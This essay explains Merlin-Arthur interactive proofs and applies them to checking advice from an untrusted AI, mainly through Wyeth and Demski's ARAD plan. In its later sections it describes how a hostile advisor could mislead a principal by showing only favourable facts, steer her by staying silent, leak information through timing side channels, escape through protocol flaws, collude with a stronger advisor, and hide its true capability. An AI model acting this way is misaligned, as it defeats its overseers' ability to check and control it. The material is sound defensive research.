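# Merlin-Arthur Interactive Proofs for Checking Advice from an Untrusted, More Capable Advisor

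## The prover, the verifier and the two guarantees

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The prover can compute far more than the verifier, but the verifier does not trust it. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985, and many of them call the prover Merlin and the verifier Arthur, the names the mathematician László Babai used in his version. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes Merlin as "infinitely intelligent but never trusted" and Arthur as reasonable but impatient.

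Arthur takes advice from a party that knows more than he does and may want to mislead him. A person or a weaker AI system that consults a stronger AI is in the same position. Arthur cannot redo the advisor's work, since he sought advice because he could not do that work himself. A good track record offers some protection against an advisor that makes honest mistakes, but much less against one that tells the truth until lying benefits it. The Merlin-Arthur approach does not rely on the advisor's honesty. Arthur accepts a claim only if it passes a check that he runs himself, and the check's designer must prove mathematically that a false claim has only a small chance of passing, whatever the advisor does.

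### Completeness and soundness

Merlin can take any number of steps, but Arthur must work in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps he takes on an input of n symbols can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Multiplication is within this limit, since the grade-school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, as Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The fastest known method for the reverse task, splitting an n-digit number into primes, takes roughly 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps, which is impractical for long numbers.

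A claim has the form "x has property L", where x is an object that both parties can see. Merlin might claim, for instance, that a certain road map has a tour that visits every town exactly once. The parties exchange messages under fixed rules, Arthur tosses coins along the way, and at the end he accepts or rejects. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, sets two conditions on the rules, which amount to this:

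- Completeness: for every true claim, there is an honest prover strategy that leads Arthur to accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: for every false claim, and for every prover strategy whatever, Arthur accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The soundness error is the largest probability with which a false claim can get through.

Completeness requires only that there is one good prover, while soundness must hold for every prover, including those who know the rules, whatever their reason for lying and however long they have spent looking for a weakness. Arthur therefore does not have to know what kind of prover he faces. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, point out that he need trust only the randomness of his own coin tosses. Soundness also holds for each claim rather than on average, so an advisor that has told 999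 truths has no better chance of getting a lie accepted on the thousandth claim.

The conditions are also asymmetric because they don't require anyone to convince Arthur that a false claim is false. His rejection of a claim therefore doesn't prove it false. If Arthur wants to know whether the claim is true or false, he needs one protocol for the claim and another for its negation. Thaler gets the same effect by having the prover first state an answer, "f(x) = y", and then try to prove it.

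The error bound of 1/3 is a convention. It is too high for practical use, but repetition reduces it. Arthur runs the protocol many times with fresh random coins and takes the majority verdict. The chance that the majority is wrong falls exponentially with the number of runs, and 250 runs bring it below one in a million. In many protocols an honest prover never fails, so Arthur can reject at the first failed run, and k runs reduce a soundness error of δ to δ^k.

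Babai and Moran (1988) defend proofs that carry a small chance of error by comparing two examples. The first is a 300-digit number that has passed 1000 independent primality tests, each of which would expose a non-prime more than half the time. The probability that a non-prime would pass them all is below 2^−1000, less than the chance of several hardware failures at once. The second is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up over 5000 pages scattered across a century of journals. Babai and Moran think a proof of that length very likely contains an oversight, though it is much harder to judge whether the oversight would be significant.

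### Certificates

In the simplest proof systems, Merlin sends one message, called the certificate, and Arthur checks it by a fixed computation, without tossing coins or asking questions. In the road map example, the certificate is the tour, and Arthur follows it on the map and ticks off the towns. A filled-in Sudoku grid is another example of a certificate. NP is the class of properties for which every true claim has a certificate that Arthur can read and check in polynomial time, and no false claim has one. The soundness error is therefore zero however powerful Merlin is, because there is no valid certificate for a false claim.

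Arthur needs Merlin here only if certificates are harder to find than to check. This is the conjecture P ≠ NP, which Aaronson says is the working assumption of essentially all complexity theorists.

Some claims also have no known short certificate. Suppose Merlin claims that the map has *no* tour of the required kind. Arthur cannot check every ordering of the towns, and nobody knows of a short message that would prove the claim for every such map. To check claims outside NP, or even to check claims in NP with less computation, Arthur needs more than a fixed computation on a fixed message.

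### Adding coins: checking a matrix product

Arthur can also use randomness. In the class MA, Merlin sends a certificate, and Arthur then tosses coins to decide how to check it. If the claim is true, there is a certificate that Arthur accepts with high probability. Any certificate for a false claim fails on most outcomes of the coin tosses. Merlin must send the certificate before Arthur tosses the coins, so he cannot tailor it to the check.

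A check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 is the standard small example. A matrix is a table of numbers. The product AB of two n by n matrices is another n by n matrix, and the schoolbook method spends n multiplications on each of its n² entries, n³ in all. (The asymptotically fastest methods need about n^2.37 steps, but they are not practical.) Merlin hands Arthur a matrix C and claims that AB = C. In a common version of the check, Arthur proceeds as follows:

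1. He makes a column r of n entries, setting each to 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin.
2. He computes Br, and multiplies the result by A to get A(Br).
3. He computes Cr.
4. He accepts if the two columns agree and rejects if they differ.

If C is the true product, A(Br) and Cr always agree. Suppose instead that A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Merlin changes the last entry of the true product, which has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), from 50 to 51. If Arthur's coins give r = (1, 0), both computations yield (19, 43) and he misses the error. If they give r = (1, 1), then A(Br) is (41, 93) while Cr is (41, 94), and he rejects. Two of the four possible choices of r expose the error.

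No wrong matrix gives Merlin a better chance than that. Let D = AB − C, so that Arthur accepts exactly when Dr is all zeros. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is then d·r_j + s, where s depends only on the other coins. Suppose Arthur tosses coin j last, so that s is already fixed. If s is zero, r_j = 1 makes the entry equal to d, and if s is not zero, r_j = 0 leaves it at s. At least one of the two outcomes makes the entry nonzero and catches Merlin, so a single check misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, however many entries he altered. Twenty checks with fresh coins all miss it with probability at most 1/2^20, about one in a million.

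Each check multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes n² multiplications of numbers each time. For 1000 by 1000 matrices, that is about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook product. Twenty checks take 60 million, or 6 percent of the schoolbook total.

Arthur can also make each check more reliable by choosing the column differently. In Thaler's version, all arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, and Arthur picks one random number r and uses the column 1, r, r², and so on up to r^(n−1). Multiplying a row of D by this column gives a polynomial in r of degree at most n − 1. If the row has a nonzero entry, the polynomial has at most n − 1 roots, so one check misses an error with probability at most (n − 1)/p. With n = 1000 and p near 2^61, that is below one in a trillion.

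*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (Dumas, 2018) gives timings for multiplying 2048 by 2048 matrices. With a protocol designed for this problem, the server took 0.65 seconds to compute the product and the client took about 0.01 seconds to check it. With a general-purpose protocol, the client needed 2.89 seconds, longer than the server took to compute the product under the specialized one. A check designed for one problem can therefore be much faster than a general method, but it covers only that problem.

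Freivalds' check is also useful for verifying larger computations, because many linear algebra algorithms spend most of their computation on matrix multiplications. Dumas describes how the prover can run such an algorithm and send the verifier every intermediate product. The verifier then reruns the algorithm but checks each product instead of computing it. The check depends only on the result, not on how the prover reached it, so it catches accidental errors as readily as deliberate ones.

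Arthur could have multiplied the matrices himself, given more time. The coins saved him work but did not let him verify anything he couldn't have verified without them. Thaler reports that this is widely believed to hold in general and that MA is believed to equal NP, which would mean that a verifier without coins could replace one with coins and be slower by at most a polynomial factor.

### Adding questions

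Arthur gains more when he can ask Merlin a question that Merlin could not prepare for. In an example from Dumas, Merlin claims that an n by n matrix A is invertible, which means that the equation Aw = b has a solution w for every column b. Arthur sends a random b, Merlin answers with a w, and Arthur checks the equation by multiplying A by w once. If A is not invertible and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, at most a fraction 1/p of all columns b have a solution. With p near a million, a lying Merlin passes one such check at most about one time in a million.

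Merlin must not be able to predict b. If Arthur always sent the same b, he would accept every non-invertible matrix for which that equation has a solution. Thaler makes the general point that if Arthur tosses no coins, Merlin can predict all of his questions, write out the entire conversation in advance and send it as a certificate. Interaction without coin tosses can therefore handle only problems in NP.

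The class AM covers these one-question protocols. Arthur tosses his coins and shows them to Merlin, who replies. If the claim is true, most outcomes of the coins have a reply that Arthur will accept, and if it is false, most have none, so Merlin usually can't prove a false claim even though he sees the coins before he replies. Babai proved that adding any fixed number of exchanges does not extend the range of claims that Merlin can prove.

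The class IP removes that cap and lets the number of exchanges grow polynomially with the length of the input. It also lets Arthur keep his coins private, though this matters less than one would expect. The range of provable claims then grows to all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length.

Arthur can pass a certificate on to a third party, who can check it afresh. A record of his conversation with Merlin is much weaker evidence, because the third party would have to trust that Arthur chose his questions at random and did not collude with Merlin. Babai and Moran suggest a partial remedy for AM. If everyone agrees on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, it can replace Arthur's coin tosses, and Merlin's reply can then be kept as evidence for others. The remedy fails if Arthur has to toss coins after Merlin has made a move.

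Babai and, separately, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced these systems at the same conference in 1985, with different aims. Babai wanted the smallest extension of NP that would include certain problems about groups of matrices. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff hoped to capture the widest class of claims that a verifier can check efficiently, and to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the claim. Their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), compares an NP proof to one "written down in a book" and an interactive proof to one "explained in class". A book's author has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer has to answer only the questions students ask.

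### Proofs and arguments

Soundness as defined above holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. In 1986 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduced a weaker kind of protocol, the interactive argument, which is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Convincing "proofs" of false claims may well exist in an argument, but the protocol relies on them being too hard to find, usually because finding one would mean breaking a cryptosystem.

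*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) shows that, under suitable assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of correctness that carries the weaker guarantee. Any real advisor, however capable, runs on finite hardware, so protection against an infinitely powerful Merlin can seem unnecessary.

The weakness is the assumption, because nobody has proved that the cryptosystems in common use are hard to break. As Aaronson notes, most of the cryptography on the internet relies on the conjecture that factoring numbers is much harder than multiplying them. An advisor much more capable than its listener is also the one most likely to find a method that the listener's experts have missed. It could then convince Arthur of falsehoods at will, and he would see nothing unusual. A proof in the strict sense avoids this risk, so Arthur has to worry only about his coins and whether he has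 carried out the check correctly.

### What soundness leaves open

Soundness only limits how likely Arthur is to accept a false claim. It does not guarantee that Merlin will answer. Completeness does not guarantee this either, because it assumes a prover who is able and willing to follow the rules, and an actual advisor may be neither. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, put AI agents in Merlin's place on 100 test cases, all built from true claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got the verifier to accept 62 of them on average over three runs, and 21 of the 40 that required several rounds of questions. In eight of those 40 cases, it found the right method but failed for another reason. Because the claims were true, it would have been a mistake to treat any rejection as evidence of a lie.

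Merlin may also be free to choose what he proves. If he wants Arthur to buy a house, he can prove that the roof is sound and not mention the foundations. Arthur is then misled even though every claim he accepts is true. More rounds or a smaller soundness error would not help, because Merlin never made a false claim.

Checking the wrong claim reliably doesn't help Arthur either. Freivalds' check takes the matrices A and B as given, so if A holds last year's prices, Arthur can confirm the product with an error probability of one in a trillion and still lose money by relying on it. Advice is safe for him only if following it leaves him no worse off in expectation, by his own values, than ignoring it. A claim can be true and proved without meeting that standard.

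## When a proved claim makes advice safe to follow

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on mathematical theories of agents, proposed a way to take advice from an AI that may be hostile. He developed the plan, called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation (ARAD), with Abram Demski, a fellow researcher in the field. ARAD uses Merlin-Arthur-style protocols to certify claims, but Wyeth also wants theorems about these protocols that establish which kinds of advice a person can follow without being harmed.

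Wyeth calls the person who takes the advice the principal. Whether advice harms her depends on her baseline, which is what she would have done without it. A rule for using advice is safe if, whatever strategy the advisor uses, she does at least as well on average by following the rule as she would at her baseline, judged by her own values. Like soundness, safety must hold against every prover, but it covers what she does with a claim as well as whether she accepts it.

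The standard is modest because an advisor that never answers is safe, and so is one that withholds its best ideas. Wyeth hopes that a principal who follows a safe rule will still get enough useful answers to become, in effect, more intelligent without changing what she wants.

### The plan step by step

1. A person whose values are worth preserving takes the role of principal.
2. Engineers build an advisor slightly more capable than she is, and train it to give answers that she can use.
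3. She consults it under a protocol, a set of rules for what she may ask and which answers she may act on. Software may carry out parts of it.
4. The engineers record what the principal and the advisor do together, and train a new system to imitate the pair.
5. That system becomes the next principal and gets a slightly more capable advisor of its own. The cycle then repeats.

Wyeth's intuition is that it can be safe to take advice from a slightly smarter agent, but not from smarter agents in general. He believes he could safely take advice from an equally smart person in a box who thinks 1.5 times as fast as he does, because checking an idea is easier than finding one and he could ignore whatever he couldn't check. The first advisor might be a person with access to a language model, since it is hard to train a model that is slightly better than a person at everything. Wyeth thinks accidentally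 training an advisor far past the principal's level would be much more dangerous, so the plan calls for rigorous tests of the advisor's abilities.

The imitation step rests on a separate argument. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could wipe them out, and explain why they think each one fails. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to Wyeth that imitation captures what a person can do at one moment but misses how she learns over months and years. He compared it to training a network on the record of a chess program's improvement to grandmaster level and expecting the network to keep improving on its own. Wyeth replied that a good enough imitation of a person would learn as she does, though he agreed that current methods are not faithful enough. The plan requires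 the protocol, but most of it could go ahead without imitation, with some loss of speed and capability.

### A gamble on ten hidden digits

Wyeth explains the protocol's logic with a gamble. The principal can take 6 dollars for certain or bet on ten published numbers. Each number n is the output of a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert, so she cannot find the input x for which f(x) = n. A fair draw picks one of the ten. She wins 10 dollars if the third binary digit of its input is 1, and nothing if it is 0.

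Each winning number adds 1 dollar to the value of the bet, because the draw picks it one time in ten and it then pays 10 dollars. If she treats the hidden digits as coin tosses, she expects five winning numbers, so the bet is worth 5 dollars to her. Without advice, she therefore takes the 6 dollars.

An advisor now offers to invert some of the numbers for her by giving her an input x for each. She checks that f(x) equals the number, then reads the third digit of x. The input is a certificate with zero soundness error as long as f never maps two inputs to the same number. Otherwise, the advisor could pick the input with the more convenient digit. Suppose she sees seven winners. The bet is then worth at least 7 dollars whatever the other three digits are, so she should take it, and she doesn't need to know why the advisor is helping.

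Suppose instead that the advisor shows her five winners and stops. If she still treats the other five digits as coin tosses, she values the bet at 5 + 2.50 = 7.50 dollars and takes it. But the advisor may have inverted all ten numbers and withheld the five losers. The bet is then worth only 5 dollars, and she gives up a dollar by accepting it, even though every claim the advisor proved to her was true.

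How much she loses depends on what the advisor wants. If it wants to hurt her and knows that she will bet on seeing five winners, it shows five when there are exactly five and otherwise stays silent. Ten fair coins come up with exactly five heads about 25 percent of the time, so she loses a dollar that often and never gains. If the advisor just wants her to bet, it shows five winners whenever there are at least five, which happens 62 percent of the time. The bet is then worth 5.99 dollars on average, almost exactly what she gave up. The 7.50 figure is right only if the advisor did not look at the other five digits, or did not let them affect what it showed her.

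Wyeth then changes the game so that she can rule selection out. Five of the numbers now come from a function that is moderately hard to invert, and the other five from a function that the advisor provably cannot invert, under some cryptographic assumption. The advisor again shows her five winners, which are all five numbers from the easier function. It cannot have picked them based on the remaining digits, because it does not know those digits. Coin-toss odds are now correct for those digits, and the bet is worth 7.50 dollars.

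In both versions, if the advisor has shown k winners and cannot invert u of the remaining numbers, the bet is worth at least k + u/2 dollars.

| Winners shown | Numbers the advisor cannot invert | Guaranteed average payout | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | $7.00 | bet |
| 5 | 0 | $5.00 | take the $6 |
| 5 | 5 | $7.50 | bet |
| 4 | 5 | $6.50 | bet |
| 3 | 5 | $5.50 | take the $6 |

The second version needs slightly more than a function f that is hard to invert. Such a function can hide most of its input but still reveal the third digit, which would let an advisor identify the winners without inverting f. The second version must therefore assume that the advisor cannot guess that digit better than chance. Someone else must also choose the numbers, because the advisor could otherwise pick inputs it liked and compute f on them to produce the numbers.

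### Cryptographic pessimism

Wyeth and Demski call the principal's strategy cryptographic pessimism. She assumes the worst about any computational fact that a hostile advisor could have worked out and selected for, and uses ordinary probabilities for facts it could not have known. Standard Bayesian reasoning, which assigns a probability to every unknown and updates it on the evidence, would also give the right answer if she knew how the advisor chose what to show her. Because she doesn't, she assumes the lowest value consistent with what she has checked.

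*Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) studies a related problem, in which an algorithm must make irrevocable decisions before it has seen all of its input. Earlier work on advice for such algorithms assumed the advice was always correct. The paper compares untrusted advice to a banker's tip, which a prudent customer might use but would not stake everything on.

Strict pessimism can also leave the principal worse off than if she had no advisor. Suppose the certain payout is 4 dollars instead of 6. Without an advisor, she would now take the bet, which is worth 5. If she consults an advisor and it says nothing, strict pessimism requires her to count all ten numbers as losers, so she takes the 4 dollars and gives up a dollar a game. She can avoid this by applying the pessimism only to departures from what she would do without an advisor. She then bets unless the advisor shows her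 at least seven losers, which would prove that the bet is worth no more than 3 dollars.

Wyeth does not have a general theory of this. He would like one in which pessimism follows from coherent reasoning exactly when it is appropriate, and he says most of the mathematics, including protocol design, remains to be done. The two gambles are the only worked examples he gives of accepting or refusing advice.

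### One bit per question

Most useful advice is not a list of digits, so the principal needs a channel for other claims. The most conservative channel Wyeth endorses carries only mathematics. The principal writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, whose proofs a program can check line by line. The advisor sends back a proof or nothing. The program checks the proof and deletes it, and the principal learns only whether it passed.

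The principal deletes the proof because a long text from a more capable advisor might contain something besides a proof. One reader of the plan illustrated the danger with a hostile civilization that ignores every message from us except valid mathematical proofs. Our mathematics is a thousand years ahead of theirs, and the reader asked which theorems we should send to bring the civilization down. Another reader, who had described the proof-checking channel in a comment that Wyeth called right, answered that a sender who can choose the theorems has far more room for manipulation than the advisor does. In this channel the principal chooses the theorem and never reads the proof, so the advisor can only decide whether to answer.

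That decision carries at most one bit of information. Over 100 questions the advisor can send at most 100 bits, about as much as a sentence of English, and only by withholding proofs it could have given. Wyeth thinks an advisor would have to be far smarter than the principal to harm her with so little information, if it could do so at all. The limit holds only if the advisor has no other way to send information. If the principal can see how long each answer took, for example, the advisor can send information in the delays, so the program should release every result at a fixed time.

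The checking program could also have a bug that lets an invalid proof pass, and a theorem about proofs does not protect her if the advisor finds it. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the plan he wrote after ARAD, Wyeth lists both this risk and escape through side channels, which are unintended ways for information to leave the box.

### Steering by silence

Even a flawless channel leaves the advisor free to choose which questions to answer. Suppose the principal can play one of two gambles or take 6 dollars. The first gamble has nine winners and the second has seven. She asks about both, and the advisor proves that the second has seven winners but says nothing about the first. She plays the second and expects 7 dollars. The rule was safe, because she expects more than her baseline of 6 dollars. But the advisor has decided which gamble she plays, and she expects 2 dollars less than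 she would have with an honest answer about both. An advisor that cares which machine she builds or which research project she pursues could steer her in the same way.

The principal can do worse than her baseline if she treats the advisor's silence as evidence. Suppose the advisor has solved every problem she has given it for a year. She then asks it to prove that a certain attack on her computer system exists, gets no proof, and concludes that the system is safe to connect to the internet. The protocol doesn't support that conclusion. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth warns that a boxed superintelligence could fail in patterns that mislead its users about alignment theory or about how intelligent it is. Misleading them about its intelligence would undermine his earlier plan, which depends on tests showing that the advisor is only slightly smarter than the principal.

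The ARAD plan has two ways of dealing with an advisor that withholds proofs. The protocol should fix a carefully chosen sequence of statements, so that the advisor cannot influence what the principal asks next. Engineers should also train the advisor to produce proofs the principal can safely use, rather than to maximize its overall success rate. An advisor that withholds proofs during training scores worse than it could, so training should push it to search as hard as it can. Wyeth regards the remaining problem as one that machine-learning engineers already work on, since they always want a system to do its task as well as it can.

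That argument is strongest when the advisor withholds proofs routinely. An advisor that stays silent on only a few important questions loses very little of its score, so training does little to correct it. An advisor can also fail to produce a proof for innocent reasons, as the tests by Shu and colleagues showed. A principal who sees one missing proof among hundreds cannot tell whether the advisor hid it, failed to find it, or was looking for a proof that does not exist.

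### Can a theorem be about harm?

Readers of the plan objected most forcefully that "harm" has no mathematical definition. Human values are complicated and fragile, and they change when people reflect on them. One critic suggested that the shortest complete description of them might be the human genome, which is nearly a gigabyte, and thought it infeasible to prove any theorem about something so complex. Another argued that proving real-world advice harmless would require either a perfect model of the world or a proof that the advisor has good goals, which the protocol was supposed to make unnecessary.

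Wyeth replies that nobody has to write the values down. The theorem should guarantee that the principal will not, on average, come to harm by her own values, and its proof should work for any principal. The gamble shows how. Let w stand for the facts that the advisor might know and she does not, such as the ten digits, and let V(a, w) be the value she expects from action a if those are the facts. Her baseline action is b. She switches from b to a only if V(a, w) is at least V(b, w) for every w that the checked claims leave open. Since the claims are true, the true w is always among those, so the action she takes is always at least as good as b in expectation. This argument assumes nothing about V, so it works for any principal.

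The principal then applies her own values when she compares the options. If she dislikes risk, she might value an amount of money by its square root. With seven proved winners, betting is worth 0.7 × √10, or about 2.21, to her, which is less than the 2.45 she gets from a certain 6 dollars. She needs proof of at least eight winners before she bets. The advisor's proof that there are seven does not depend on her preferences or anyone else's.

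So the reply addresses the objection of the critic who asked for a definition of human values, but it does much less about the need for a model of the world. In the gamble, the rules state exactly how each digit affects the payout, and the principal can list every possible w. A patient deciding whether to take a new drug has no such list. She can ask for a proof that a molecule fits a receptor in some mathematical model, but no theorem shows that the model predicts what the drug will do to her liver. Wyeth accepts that he cannot have a proof about everything in the world. He hopes for statistical guarantees, and for what he calls heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it. He describes their use with an untrusted advisor as an open research question.

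In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson has a similar worry about using interactive proofs on AI systems. The theorems all start from a formal statement, and he asks how anyone would formalize "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suspects this is about 90 percent of the problem, though he still hopes something will come of the approach. Wyeth's principal never asks for a proof that the advisor is nice, so she avoids the hardest case, but she still has to put each question into formal language without losing what she meant. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) identifies that as the job left to people even in pure mathematics, where a program can check the proof but a human has to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. If the principal asks for a proof that her software never prints her password, she may get a valid proof for software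 that leaks the password in some other way.

The phrase "by her own values" must also specify when the principal holds those values. Wyeth and Demski start from the observation that a person can learn to make better decisions without coming to want different things. A reader replied that this contradicts common experience, and that he no longer agreed with his past self after freeing himself of state propaganda. If the principal judges advice by the values she holds afterwards, an advisor can pass the test by changing them, but if she judges by her earlier values, she may have to reject advice that she would later be grateful for. This choice matters little with a one-bit channel, because the advisor has so little to persuade her with. It would matter much more for the advice on how to reason well that Wyeth hopes later advisors could give.

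### Using one advisor to check another

In the later rounds of the plan, the principal and her first advisor consult a stronger one together. It is not obvious what the weaker advisor contributes. It could prove that a certain kind of advice is safe to accept, but the stronger advisor could supply the same proof, and it would be equally good from either. Wyeth mostly suggests using the weaker advisor to prepare. The principal can practise with it, have it search for security holes in the software that will connect her to the stronger advisor, or ask it to prove that a faster proof checker is as reliable as the one she already trusts. More ambitiously, the weaker advisor could propose the next protocol and prove it safe.

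The last suggestion makes collusion possible. The weaker advisor might recommend a protocol that meets its formal specification but has a side channel that the specification does not cover. The stronger advisor could use the side channel to escape and then help the weaker advisor in return. Wyeth proposes being especially strict about advice on protocols, even if this makes the process much slower. The advisors would not send each other messages, and no advisor would design the next layer on its own.

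A critic pointed out that the advisors might not need a deal, because if they all had the same bad goal, each would help the next without being promised anything in return. Wyeth considers a shared goal very unlikely because the advisors come from separate training runs. This is the weaker part of his answer, since separate runs with similar data and methods could easily go wrong in similar ways. The restrictions on messages and protocol design do not depend on the advisors having different goals. Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25 percent even if people carried out the whole plan correctly, though he thought such a failure might come early enough to recover from.

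### What the advisor worked out beforehand

Wyeth later added a note to the plan saying that he now doubts it is workable as it stands, because he thinks nobody can put a reasonable limit on what a language model has computed. An engineer can limit an advisor to one minute on one machine, but the advisor's training may have used thousands of machines for months. The model retains some of that computation in compressed form and can use it within the minute.

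In the second gamble, the principal relied on the advisor being unable to invert five of the numbers. She might have calculated that inverting one takes a thousand years on the machine she gave it. That calculation assumes the advisor did no useful work beforehand. If it found a shortcut during training, or stored a large table of partial results, it may know all ten digits, and a bet she values at 7.50 dollars may be worth 5 dollars.

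*Paradigms for computation*, the essay by Wyeth that led to the note, explains why theory offers little help. A trained network is more like a circuit built for inputs of a fixed size than like a short program. For any problem and any fixed input size, there is a circuit that solves it, since the circuit can contain a table of the answers. For long inputs the table would be impossibly large, but much smaller circuits might exist, and researchers have almost no methods for proving that they don't. Wyeth suspects that some would work for reasons hundreds of years beyond present mathematics. He would need a theory of how learning in advance turns into ability on the spot, and he knows of no well-developed one.

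A principal who controls the puzzle can partly defend herself by choosing the function at random from a very large family after training has ended. A table prepared for one function is then useless for another, which is also why websites add random characters to a password before they scramble and store it. This defence fails against a shortcut that works for the whole family, and she cannot use it when the hard question comes from the world, such as what effects a drug has.

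AI systems have also begun to find such shortcuts. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* discusses an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, produced both. Neither breaks the ciphers in everyday use, but anyone who assumes that an advisor cannot invert some function is predicting what systems of this kind will be able to do. The evidence for most such assumptions is that people have tried and failed. *New website* announces a survey that tries to estimate how many hours people have spent on the problems behind public-key encryption.

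The doubt does not affect the first gamble. Seven proved winners are worth 7 dollars whatever the advisor knows and however it learned it. The one-bit channel also still guarantees that the statements she accepts are true. But she can no longer justify using ordinary odds for anything she has not checked, and she loses the plan's assurance that an advisor is only slightly ahead of her. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth finds it very hard to imagine how anyone would verify that a boxed agent is no smarter than expected, or prove that a given level of intelligence is safe for any real task.

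Wyeth still thinks ARAD is a simplified version of the alignment problem on which theorists could make progress, but his own work has moved elsewhere. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* drops the advisors and tries to build an AI that imitates one particular person, with the help of recordings from that person's brain. In July 2026 he announced a research group, AIXI Labs, named after a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. According to the announcement, it seems infeasible to build a theory of AI safety directly on efficient algorithms, because that would more or less mean replacing deep learning.

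## Proving that two graphs differ by asking hidden questions

In the gamble, the advisor could prove each hidden digit with a certificate. The claim that two graphs are different has no known short certificate in general. But in the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a protocol for proving it that works like a blind tasting.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a set of edges that each join two vertices. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one can turn it into the other, so that both have the same vertices and the same edges.

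If two graphs are isomorphic, the matching between their vertices is a certificate. Aharonov and Vazirani (2012) note in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* that Arthur can check it in about n² steps for graphs with n vertices. To prove that the graphs are *not* isomorphic, Merlin seems to need to rule out every possible matching. There are n! of these (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), a number with 35,660 digits when n is 10,000.

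Merlin can sometimes take a shortcut by pointing out a simple difference between the graphs. For example, if only one graph has a vertex with seven edges, Arthur can confirm this by counting. But nobody has proved that non-isomorphic graphs always differ in some property that Arthur can check in polynomial time. Aaronson reports strong evidence that short certificates exist for all such pairs, but no one has found a way to write them.

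### The blind test

The protocol has four steps:

1. Arthur tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, G or H, and keeps the result secret.
2. He renames the vertices of that graph at random, with all n! renamings equally likely, and sends the renamed graph K to Merlin.
3. Merlin answers "G" or "H".
4. Arthur rejects if the answer is wrong. Otherwise he starts again with a new coin toss and a new renaming, and he accepts after 20 correct answers.

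Suppose G and H each have four vertices and three edges. G is a triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3, plus an isolated vertex 4. H is a star, with vertex 1 joined to 2, 3 and 4. If the coin picks H and Arthur renames vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2, he sends Merlin the edges 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4. Vertex 3 is on all three edges, which cannot happen in a renamed copy of G, so Merlin answers "H". An honest Merlin can make the same check in every round, so he always answers correctly.

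Arthur could tell these two graphs apart himself. If they had 10,000 vertices each, he might not be able to, but his part in the protocol would still be easy, because in each round he would go through at most 50 million pairs of vertices.

Now suppose Merlin lies and claims that a star centred on vertex 1 differs from a star centred on vertex 2. Whichever star Arthur picks, K's centre is equally likely to be any of the four vertices. If the centre is 3, for example, six renamings of each star would produce K. K therefore contains no information about the coin, so Merlin is right half the time, however powerful he is. The same is true of any two isomorphic graphs. His chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is 1/2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576.

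The renaming has to be fully random. If Arthur always left vertex 1 in place, the first star would always have its centre there and the second never would, so Merlin would win every round.

Arthur can run a similar test on things other than graphs. Suppose an advisor claims that two hospitals' X-ray images differ in a way no doctor can see. Arthur picks a hospital by coin toss, draws a new image from it and asks the advisor which hospital it came from. Twenty correct answers are good evidence that the images differ, but the difference may be trivial, such as file size. Randomly renaming a graph's vertices removes everything except its structure, but Arthur has no equally thorough way to remove irrelevant differences from an image.

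### Keeping the coin secret

The proof of soundness assumes that Merlin cannot see Arthur's coin, which Aaronson calls a physical assumption. If Merlin could see which graph Arthur started with, he would answer every question correctly even when the graphs were isomorphic. The proof can therefore be no more convincing than Arthur's belief that Merlin cannot look, which is not based on mathematics. Aaronson notes that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, depends on a similar assumption that the machine is not secretly consulting a human.

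The assumption that Arthur's coin tosses are hidden from the prover is harder to justify when the prover is an AI that runs on Arthur's computer or on the same network. Arthur's program might write its coin tosses to a log that the AI can read, or derive them from the time of day, which the AI can guess.

The message itself can also reveal the coin flip. Suppose Arthur's files list the edges of the first star as 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 and those of the second as 1–2, 2–3, 2–4. His program renumbers the vertices but keeps everything in the same order. In the first edge of the message, the centre then comes first if he picked the first star and second if he picked the second, so Merlin can always tell which star he picked. Arthur can fix this by sorting the numbers within each edge, and then the edges, before he sends them, but he has to notice the problem first. He can't detect it from Merlin's answers,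 because a Merlin who knows the coin flip answers correctly, just as an honest one does.

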